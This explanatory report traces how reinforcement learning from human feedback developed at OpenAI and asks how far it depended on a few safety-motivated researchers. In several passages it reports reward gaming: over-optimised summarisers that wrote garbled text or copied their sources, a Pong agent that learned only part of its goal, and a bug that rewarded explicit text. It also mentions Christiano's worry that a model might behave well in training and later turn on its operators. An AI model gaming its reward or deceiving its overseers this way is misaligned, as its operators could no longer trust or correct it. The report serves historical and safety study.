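# Whether the rise of RLHF at OpenAI depended on a few safety-motivated researchers

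## What is RLHF, and what would it mean for its rise to depend on a few people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare several outputs and say which is best, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. OpenAI began work on the method in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots, and applied it to language models in 2019. By 2022 it had used RLHF to make InstructGPT, versions of its language model GPT-3 that follow written instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible.

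Researchers who wanted to make AI safe did most of the early work on RLHF. One of them, Paul Christiano, later defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) against arguments that it had done more harm than good. How much credit or blame these researchers deserve depends on what would have happened without their work. If engineers with no interest in safety would have built the same thing a few months later, the safety researchers deserve little of either.

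### Why a base model does not reliably follow instructions

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. During training, it is given passages from the internet and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training process then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

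This procedure does not train a model to treat a request as something to act on. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the company's base model of 2020. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, since such an instruction on a web page may well belong to a list of exercises. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led research at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), similarly contrasted predicting the next word with doing the task a user wants done.

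*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, stresses at the outset that making a model larger does not by itself fix this. Lambert's textbook has an example from a much later model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governorship of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and other further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Base models can give useful answers, but users have to word their prompts carefully to get them.

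### The procedure, step by step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the whole loop for language models, and Ouyang and colleagues followed it closely. The loop starts by sampling several outputs from the model for the same prompt, which differ because sampling involves chance. Ziegler and colleagues sampled four outputs per prompt from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Ouyang and colleagues sampled between four and nine, mostly from a version of GPT-3 that had already learned to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

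A paid worker, called a labeler, then picks the best output or ranks them all. Each judgement of which output is best is called a comparison. A full ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and the labeler has to read the prompt only once. Scores out of ten would carry more information in principle, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and their tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. Even the researchers, when choosing among four outputs, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

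The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. Researchers usually build it from a copy of the language model with a new final layer, because judging text requires some grasp of language. The number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied to clips of robots and games. For two outputs A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

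P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of judgements will favour A. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means 95% for the higher-scoring option. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference in points between two players gives the odds of a game. Training then adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices labelers made. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B.

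RLHF uses a reward model because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million outputs per run, but their simplest tasks, which involved continuing a text in a given style, needed only 5,000 human comparisons. The reward model did the rest of the scoring.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores outputs in place of the labelers. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model so that outputs with better scores than expected become more likely, in steps small enough to keep training stable. Too much of this training makes the outputs worse, because the reward model was trained on a limited range of text and PPO can push the language model towards odd outputs that the reward model scores too highly. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize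 with human feedback*, from 2020, gives an example. An over-trained model summarised a post by a man asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, and its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

The remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the starting model. PPO maximises a corrected reward:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the outputs of the model in training, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With β at 0.1, consider a sensible answer that has a reward of 2.0 and is 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is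 0.3 and R is 1.7. A garbled answer has a higher reward, 2.5, but is 20,000 times as likely as at the start, so its penalty is 0.99 and its R is only 1.51. With β at 0.01, the penalties shrink to 0.03 and 0.10, and the garbled answer has the higher R.

The penalty keeps the text natural and within the range where the reward model is reliable. An accident at OpenAI showed what happens when the text stays natural but the reward is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a bug made one training run optimize for low ratings while preserving natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model was producing only that kind of text by the time the researchers woke up.

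Researchers can repeat the cycle by generating new outputs, collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model. Lambert now treats RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Post-training is the work that turns a base model into a usable one.

### Four meanings of "depended on"

The claim that RLHF's rise at OpenAI depended on a few researchers could mean that without them it would never have happened, or that it would have happened later, in another form, or first at another laboratory.

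The claim that RLHF would never have been developed without these few researchers is very hard to defend. It would require evidence that other people had the ingredients, saw the possibility and permanently rejected it. A single independent version of the method would be enough to disprove the claim, and the group's own papers point to closely related earlier work. Christiano and colleagues traced their basic approach to work from 2012 and 2014, and described their contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks. Christiano himself wrote in 2023 that as RLHF grows in importance, it becomes more and more certain that somebody would have done it.

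Most of the disagreement is about how much later RLHF would have arrived without these researchers. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it could have made no difference. He replied: "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He added that most of science and engineering has its effect in this way. That seems right, but the claim is nearly empty without an estimate of the delay. The useful evidence is when teams outside the group reached the same stage, and whether better base models would have removed the obstacles in their way regardless. Independent work at nearly the same time would suggest a short delay. Adoption after 2017 is weaker evidence, because by then anyone could read the paper.

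Whether RLHF would have taken another form without Christiano's group depends partly on what "RLHF" means. Another commenter under Christiano's post noted that some people use it only for PPO against a reward model, while others include any reinforcement learning in which human reviewers supply the reward signal. The broader definition includes an OpenAI technique that fine-tuned a model on the outputs reviewers had rated highest, which a company without the group could easily have developed. Design choices that follow from the group's particular aims would be evidence that it shaped the method. For instance, Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, which favours comparisons over examples to imitate. This evidence would be weaker if teams with purely practical aims made the same choices.

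Another laboratory might also have developed RLHF first, which would have changed OpenAI's history but hardly changed the world's. Evidence for this would be a rival that had a capable language model, labelers and a project already under way. Projects that began by copying OpenAI or hiring its staff would be evidence against it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is an awkward case because its safety team worked with OpenAI on the 2017 paper. If DeepMind had carried on alone, RLHF would not have depended on the people at OpenAI, but it would still have depended on researchers worried about safety.

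### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that larger models created the demand for RLHF. These models could already produce good answers some of the time, and a company that had paid for them had a strong reason to look for a way to get those answers reliably. OpenAI said its human-feedback training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The push towards larger models also began separately from alignment work. Christiano pointed out in the same comments that generative pretraining came from Alec Radford at OpenAI and had nothing to do with alignment.

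Another account is that RLHF rose mainly because of customers. From 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to the model, and those customers wanted the model to do tasks for them. Their demand may explain why OpenAI put RLHF into a product, but it can hardly explain the RLHF papers from 2017 and 2019.

OpenAI was able to get human labels through existing companies. Ziegler and colleagues bought their comparisons from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Other companies with money could have done the same.

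### Who counts as safety-motivated

In this report, a safety-motivated researcher is someone whose stated reason for the work, preferably stated at the time, was to reduce risks from advanced AI. Someone who also gave a commercial or scientific reason still qualifies. Wanting a product to be less rude or less often wrong does not qualify, and working on a safety team is not enough by itself. Some statements are hard to classify. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2022, told Axios that as AI systems grow more powerful, it becomes more important that they follow their operators' intentions. He was looking ahead to more powerful systems, but paying customers also want systems that follow their operators' intentions.

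Statements from 2017 are better evidence of motive than later ones because nobody knew then that the method would end up in ChatGPT. That June, DeepMind (2017) justified the research by the danger of getting an AI system's goal even slightly wrong, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gave the same reason a day later. Christiano published his account in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, when he had the work to defend against critics. His account may well be accurate, but people tend to remember their motives as tidier than they were. The older statements have a slant too, since OpenAI's 2017 post closed by inviting readers to join its safety team, which gave OpenAI a reason to emphasize safety. A choice that required sacrifice, such as spending years on the method before anyone could sell it, would be better evidence than any statement.

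### Timeline, 2015 to 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Christiano's first post on the approach |
| June 2017 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 |
| September 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 |
| June 2020 | OpenAI's API |
| September 2020 | *Learning to summarize with human feedback* |
| January 2021 | First InstructGPT models on the API |
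| Early 2021 | Christiano's departure from OpenAI |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT as the API's default |
| March 2022 | The InstructGPT paper |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |

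## Who took human feedback from Atari games to language models, and why?

Paul Christiano published his first post on training AI with human evaluations in 2015, two years before OpenAI began work on the method. He later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he already thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take actions they would rate highly. He contrasted this with attempts to write down human values as a formula or to formally define what it means for a system to have little impact on the world.

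Christiano recalled that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many of the alignment researchers, thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital, explains part of the difficulty. Researchers can label a set of images once and train many models on it. But a person's judgement of one system's decision is mostly useful for training that system, because a different system will make different decisions and end up in different situations.

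Christiano (2017) gave a reason to care about this expense in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides. He made them in January of that year, when he was at UC Berkeley and the method did not yet have any results to defend. He wanted to produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems work, and to make them nearly as efficient as the originals. Otherwise, he warned, there would be an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. On this view, expensive feedback is a safety problem as well as a practical one, since developers who find it too costly will do without it.

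### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and chose human feedback as his project. He considered testing the method first with synthetic feedback, in which a program stands in for the person and always prefers the clip that earned more points. That would have shown whether a system could learn from a practical number of judgements. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that going straight to real human feedback would be more compelling.

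The resulting paper had six authors. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The published version lists Tom Brown's affiliation as Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks without letting them see the tasks' scores. Labelers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which usually took three to five seconds. After 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true score. The evidence for each task is weak, since each human-feedback result comes from a single training run and an author labeled the clips for two tasks.

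The Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. The agents learned a good deal on most of them and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but in Q*bert they never learned to pass the first level. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, or about 0.1% according to the conference abstract.

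The method was meant for tasks that have no score, so the researchers also tried to teach behaviours that nobody had written a reward for. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, where players normally score by overtaking, an agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons. These results show that about an hour of human time can be enough, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and hired labelers might not have done as well.

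Amodei's advice led to findings that a purely synthetic version of the paper would have missed. On most of the Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as the same amount of synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and was often comparable to synthetic feedback with 40% fewer labels. Human feedback did badly on Q*bert, and the researchers suspected this was because people found short clips of the game confusing. In Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car, so it seldom earns points to learn from, whereas the labelers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

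The project also weakened the objection that human feedback was too expensive, at least for games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in labelers' time. They argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit, because computing already cost about as much as labeling.

The researchers first gave a practical reason for the work. Reinforcement learning had done well on tasks with a clear score, but many useful tasks, such as cleaning a table, have none. If a designer invents a simple score for one, the system may earn it without doing what the designer wanted. The researchers connected this problem to recent concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart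 Russell, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Christiano and four others had written in 2016. They said that communicating people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

One of their experiments produced a small example of the problem. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and never updated the reward model, it sometimes captured only part of the goal in Pong. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

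DeepMind's researchers stayed with Atari for the next project. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with recordings of people playing. Four of the authors were at DeepMind, and the other two, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, were at OpenAI. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. The full method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and human players in two. However, most of the experiments used synthetic feedback, which Amodei had persuaded Christiano not to rely on.

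### A prototype that failed, and a new team

Christiano wanted to move to language models immediately. He considered language the most important domain for studying both RLHF and alignment, and he planned to have a version working in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of neural network than the transformers used in GPT models. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano mentioned it only briefly in his 2023 account and gave no measurements, so it is hard to tell whether the models were too weak or the method needed more work.

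Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. According to Christiano, Irving also thought language models were the most important domain and was more convinced of this than Christiano was. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models with human feedback. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019, more than a year after Christiano's original target.

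Christiano had the idea of applying RLHF to language and had tried it once, but the version that worked came from a team that Irving started. If Irving had not joined, Christiano might have tried again with transformers, perhaps later and with less help. This account of Irving's role comes from Christiano, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, since it takes some of the credit away from him.

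### Why RLHF was a first step

Christiano and Irving both saw RLHF as groundwork for other methods. Christiano expected simple versions of it to run into trouble eventually, and perhaps to be unworkable. He thought people would find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and that a system might behave well during training but later turn on its operators too quickly for them to detect or correct it.

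The methods he and Irving hoped to build next were meant to help people judge work they could not evaluate unaided. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, and the AI then learns from the combined answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described debate in *AI Safety via Debate* in 2018, and Christiano and Amodei published a paper on amplification with Buck Shlegeris later that year. DeepMind's researchers had a related plan. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Martic, Legg and three others proposed learning a reward model from the user's feedback to create agents that behave as the user intends.

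All of these proposals need a system that can learn from a limited number of costly human judgements. Christiano wrote that researchers couldn't implement anything more elaborate until they had such a system working, and that he worked on RLHF to make the later work possible and to motivate it. He also thought that until someone built RLHF, it would be hard to persuade other researchers to study how it might fail.

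Amplification and debate also need language, because people and AI systems exchange questions, answers and arguments in words. OpenAI gave this reason in its 2019 post, describing language as necessary for methods that examine the reasoning behind people's preferences. This explains why the group moved from games to language when language models were still poor at most tasks, though a team that wanted better chatbots or translation would also have had good reason to make the move.

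The later steps took longer than Christiano had hoped. He had planned a first amplification prototype with language models for around the end of 2018, and later said this timeline was about 2.5 times too optimistic. In the comments under his 2023 post, he said he had also been wrong, by about two orders of magnitude, about how large models would need to be before debate and methods that break questions into parts started giving interesting results. He had expected this to happen with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3.

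### GPT-2 and the copying summarizers

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the easier tasks, the model had to continue a book passage in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to those from the version without human feedback 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear further improvement. For happy continuations, the researchers also trained a model using an automatic classifier of positive product reviews instead of human comparisons. Labelers preferred the model trained on human comparisons in 77% of cases, so the human judgements captured something the classifier missed.

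Summarization went less well. The researchers collected 60,000 comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts and another 60,000 for summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, but the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The researchers called them "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy, usually skipping an opening such as "hi" or "hello".

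Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each task and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements the source supported. For GPT-2 without fine-tuning, the count was 6 on each task. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, it was 8 on Reddit and 19 on news, and the errors often came from swapping names or joining pieces of information that did not belong together.

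Labelers preferred the trained model's copied summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news. The researchers disagreed and thought the human-written summaries conveyed the overall message better. They suspected that labelers in a hurry were checking whether a summary was copied as a quick way to judge its accuracy.

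The model was a disappointing summarizer, since a program can copy three sentences without any training. It was more useful for safety research, because it had learned what the labelers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted. The researchers noticed this only because they read the summaries themselves.

The stated reasons for the project varied with the audience. In the paper's introduction, Ziegler and colleagues said they were motivated by language tasks with too few good examples to imitate and where automatic scores are poor substitutes for the real goal. In a post for general readers, OpenAI said the motivation was moving "safety techniques closer to the general task of 'machines talking to humans'", and added that human feedback lets developers include criteria such as "don't lie" in training. At the end of the paper, the researchers called the work important from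 both "a capability and safety perspective". For capability, they argued that imitation alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own text, and that the goal of a dialogue is hard to define without the person taking part in it. For safety, they pointed to amplification, debate and DeepMind's plan, all of which depend on people and models communicating.

It would be a mistake to pick one of these reasons as the real one. The capability argument was sound, and a researcher with no interest in AI risk could have found it sufficient. But without Irving and Christiano, who were also motivated by safety, perhaps no one at OpenAI would have acted on it in 2018.

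### The 2020 summarization paper

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. For its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team returned to Reddit posts and tried to fix what had gone wrong. The researchers used models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first applied supervised fine-tuning on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then reinforcement learning. They also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, where the 2019 team had collected them during training, and they worked much more closely with the labelers.

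The researchers filtered the Reddit data to 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit how much length distorted the results. Labelers made about 65,000 comparisons. The researchers measured the outcome by how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's writer had supplied.

The smaller model trained with human feedback won 61% of the time, while a model about ten times its size that had only had supervised fine-tuning won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model with human feedback won about 70%. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, which contain more of the post, and the figure fell to about 65% when the researchers corrected for length. In a separate test, labelers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the Reddit users'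 own summaries.

The training also carried over to news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained only on Reddit posts, summarized them almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and in about half as many tokens. The result gave some hope that human feedback could teach a general habit of writing what people want.

When the researchers over-trained models against an early version of the reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. They also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

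Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one GPU, and labelers spent thousands of hours on the training data. Because of the cost, the researchers did not also buy an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries and train a model to imitate them. The 61% and 43% figures therefore show how RLHF compared with imitating ordinary Reddit users, but not how it would have compared with imitating careful writers.

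Stiennon and colleagues emphasized safety more than either earlier OpenAI paper. They wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their methods. When a summarizer makes up a fact, the mistake is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They were particularly interested in extending human feedback to tasks where people can't easily judge the output, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge it, citing the amplification paper. They also warned that others could use the same techniques to make models more persuasive or manipulative.

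### The safety and Reflection teams

The papers from 2017 and 2019 list each author's employer but not their team. OpenAI was already recruiting for a safety team in June 2017. Christiano described the group that Irving started in 2018 simply as a larger team working on language models.

In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues called the work a joint project of OpenAI's Reflection team, which Christiano led. The footnote covers seven of the nine authors: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano. The first four shared the main credit and were listed in random order, while Lowe and Voss were full-time contributors for most of the project. The footnote leaves out Radford and Amodei, which suggests that they contributed from outside the team.

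Reflection seems to have been the continuation of Irving's group. Ziegler, Stiennon and Wu had worked on the 2019 paper, and the 2020 paper thanks Irving for guidance on earlier iterations of the project. Introducing Christiano on the podcast AXRP in 2021, Daniel Filan said Christiano had run OpenAI's "language model alignment team", probably the same group. Leike, by then at OpenAI, took over when Christiano left at the start of 2021. The group had three leaders in about three years, and all had published on AI safety before taking charge.

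The group had help from other OpenAI staff. Stiennon and colleagues thanked Brown, Ben Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah for training and evaluating the base models, and many others at OpenAI for the computing infrastructure. The following table shows each paper's authors.

| Researcher | 2017, Atari and robots | 2018, Atari | 2019, GPT-2 | 2020, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Author | Author | Author | Author |
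| Christiano | Author | – | Author | Author |
| Leike, Legg | Author | Author | – | – |
| Martic | Author | – | – | – |
| Brown | Author | – | Author | – |
| Irving | – | Author | Author | – |
| Ibarz, Pohlen | – | Author | – | – |
| Radford | – | – | Author | Author |
| Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu | – | – | Author | Author |
| Ouyang, Lowe, Voss | – | – | – | Author |

### What each person's motives were

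Christiano's motive is the best documented. Besides the 2017 slides, there is *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which the research group AI Impacts recorded in August 2019, a month before the GPT-2 paper. He said he was acting from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future, and was looking for things that could make the world irreversibly worse. He guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he called that figure "kind of a random number". He thought good preparation might cut the loss to 5%, and one more researcher might contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. These estimates gave him a reason to work on alignment of any kind, and he chose RLHF in particular because of the argument about first steps.

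Only Amodei was an author of all four papers, and he may have mattered more than the usual focus on Christiano suggests. He was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, so his interest in safety is well documented from before and during the work. He also co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, which makes it harder to separate his interest in safety from an interest in building capable language models. In his best-known contribution to the 2017 project, he insisted on real human feedback to make the demonstration convincing, and a manager with either interest might have given the same advice.

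The strongest evidence from the time of Irving's motives is *AI Safety via Debate*, which he wrote as lead author in the year he started the language model team. Christiano's statement that Irving wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate fits well with this. Leike, Legg and Martic set out their aims in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which presented aligning agents with users' intentions as a neglected problem in AI safety. They wrote it in November 2018, after the first Atari paper but long before RLHF had any commercial value.

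Radford is the clearest case of an important contributor with no evident safety motive. He helped with the LSTM prototype, co-authored the 2019 and 2020 papers and the paper that introduced PPO, and led the work on the GPT models that the team later fine-tuned. Neither the papers nor Christiano's account gives a safety reason for his involvement, and his other research at the time was about getting models to learn from large amounts of text.

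Most of the remaining contributors are harder to classify. Wu co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Wu, Brown and Ziegler all co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so they had worked on capable language models as well as human feedback. For them, and for Stiennon, Ouyang, Lowe and Voss, the RLHF papers give only reasons that every author signed. A shared statement is weak evidence of any one person's motives, as Radford's name on the 2020 paper shows. Joining a team whose leader talked openly about AI risk suggests some sympathy with its aims, but OpenAI was also one of the few places where a researcher could work with such large models.

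The people who proposed the projects and led the teams had all already given safety reasons for their research. Some of the people who made the projects work may have had other reasons, or none that they wrote down. The common claim that safety researchers built RLHF is therefore broader than the evidence supports.

The leaders' actions were consistent with their stated reasons. They worked on human feedback for three years before OpenAI had an API to sell it through, and continued after one prototype failed and the first summarizers mostly learned to copy. In a comment on his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that "we were doing it before it was a big deal commercially". So they probably didn't do it mainly for money. Scientific curiosity could also explain their persistence, since it keeps many researchers working on unprofitable problems for longer than three years, but curiosity alone would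 not explain why Christiano and Irving planned from the start to move on to amplification and debate.

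## Were other researchers already close to the same method?

By 2017, researchers in a small field called preference-based reinforcement learning had been training agents on people's judgements for several years. Christiano and colleagues listed ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They took their overall approach from one research group in this field and their way of asking people for judgements from another.

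### Learning from preferences before 2017

In 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published *APRIL* ("active preference-learning based reinforcement learning"). Their system showed an expert one behaviour after another, and the expert said whether each was better than the best so far. The system fitted a scoring function to these answers and used it to choose what to show next. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their own algorithm followed the same basic approach as this paper and a 2014 sequel. But Akrour's group had worked on much smaller problems, with at most four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features.

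Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, published *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* in the same year. Their system showed an expert, which in their experiments was a program, two short runs that began in the same situation and asked which was better. It used the answers to estimate the expert's target behaviour, then copied that behaviour without reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues borrowed the question format but let the two clips start in different situations, because a complex simulator can't always return to a chosen starting point.

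In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watched the agent and signalled approval or disapproval as it acted. A model learned to predict these signals, and the agent chose the actions that the model predicted the person would approve. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that TAMER also learned a reward function, but noted that its tasks were simple enough for an agent to master quickly. Some other systems learned only while a person was giving feedback, which would be unworkable for Atari games that take thousands of hours of play to learn.

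The 2017 paper added deep neural networks for the agent and the reward model, so nobody had to write features by hand. This made it possible to train robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. The larger networks required changes to the training, such as averaging several reward models and assuming that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also asked people to compare short clips, whereas Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole runs. The shorter clips helped Christiano's group collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as many hours.

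So the idea was at least five years old, and other researchers were already scaling up related methods. Christiano and colleagues described their paper as part of a recent trend of applying large neural networks to reward learning, citing work from 2016 and 2017 on learning from demonstrations. In September 2017, three months after their paper appeared, Stone and three colleagues released Deep TAMER, which learned the Atari game Bowling from 15 minutes of live human feedback. Without Christiano's group, then, the method would probably have been applied to games only a little later.

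### Translation and summarization

The closest parallels in language came from two German universities. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), from Heidelberg, combined human judgements, a reward model and reinforcement learning 16 months before OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language. The Heidelberg researchers wanted to adapt a German-to-English translation system to TED talks without paying for reference translations. Sixteen students rated 800 machine translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in pairs.

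The researchers measured the results with BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a reference. The system scored 27.0 before training, 28.1 after training on a reward model fitted to the five-point ratings, and 27.8 after training on one fitted to comparisons. Training directly on the 800 ratings, without a reward model, raised the score to only 27.5, because the system could not learn from translations that nobody had rated. These gains are modest, and training on real TED translations could have added up to 7 points. The researchers also had to use 90,000 automatically scored translations to keep the reward models from overfitting to the small set of human ratings.

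Kreutzer and colleagues cited the 2017 paper and followed it in fitting a reward model to comparisons. But their best result came from the five-point ratings, which didn't require fitting a model to comparisons. The Heidelberg group had also been training translation systems on simulated ratings before 2017, and real ratings were an obvious next step. They made their system's sampling less random to keep it from producing translations unlike those the reward model had seen. OpenAI later handled the same problem with a KL penalty.

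*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), by Böhm, Gao and colleagues at Darmstadt, came even closer to OpenAI's method. It appeared in the same month as OpenAI's paper, and Ziegler and colleagues called it concurrent work. Most researchers who used reinforcement learning for summarization rewarded systems for a high ROUGE score, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found a correlation of only about 0.3. More than half of the summaries with high ROUGE scores were not good according to the human raters.

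They replaced ROUGE with a reward model built on BERT, a language model from Google, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings. They tried training it to predict the ratings and training it to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher. The second method generally worked better, and it used the same Bradley-Terry formula that OpenAI used. When they trained a summarizer on the reward model's scores, five people gave its summaries of 30 news articles an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems. They also tested a second summarizer on 20 articles, and three people preferred the version trained on the learned reward for 75% of the articles and the version trained on ROUGE for 15%.

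This was RLHF, except that reinforcement learning trained only the part of each system that selected sentences. In the second system, a separate component rephrased the chosen sentences, and human feedback never changed it. Ziegler and colleagues trained the whole language model, so human feedback could affect every word it wrote.

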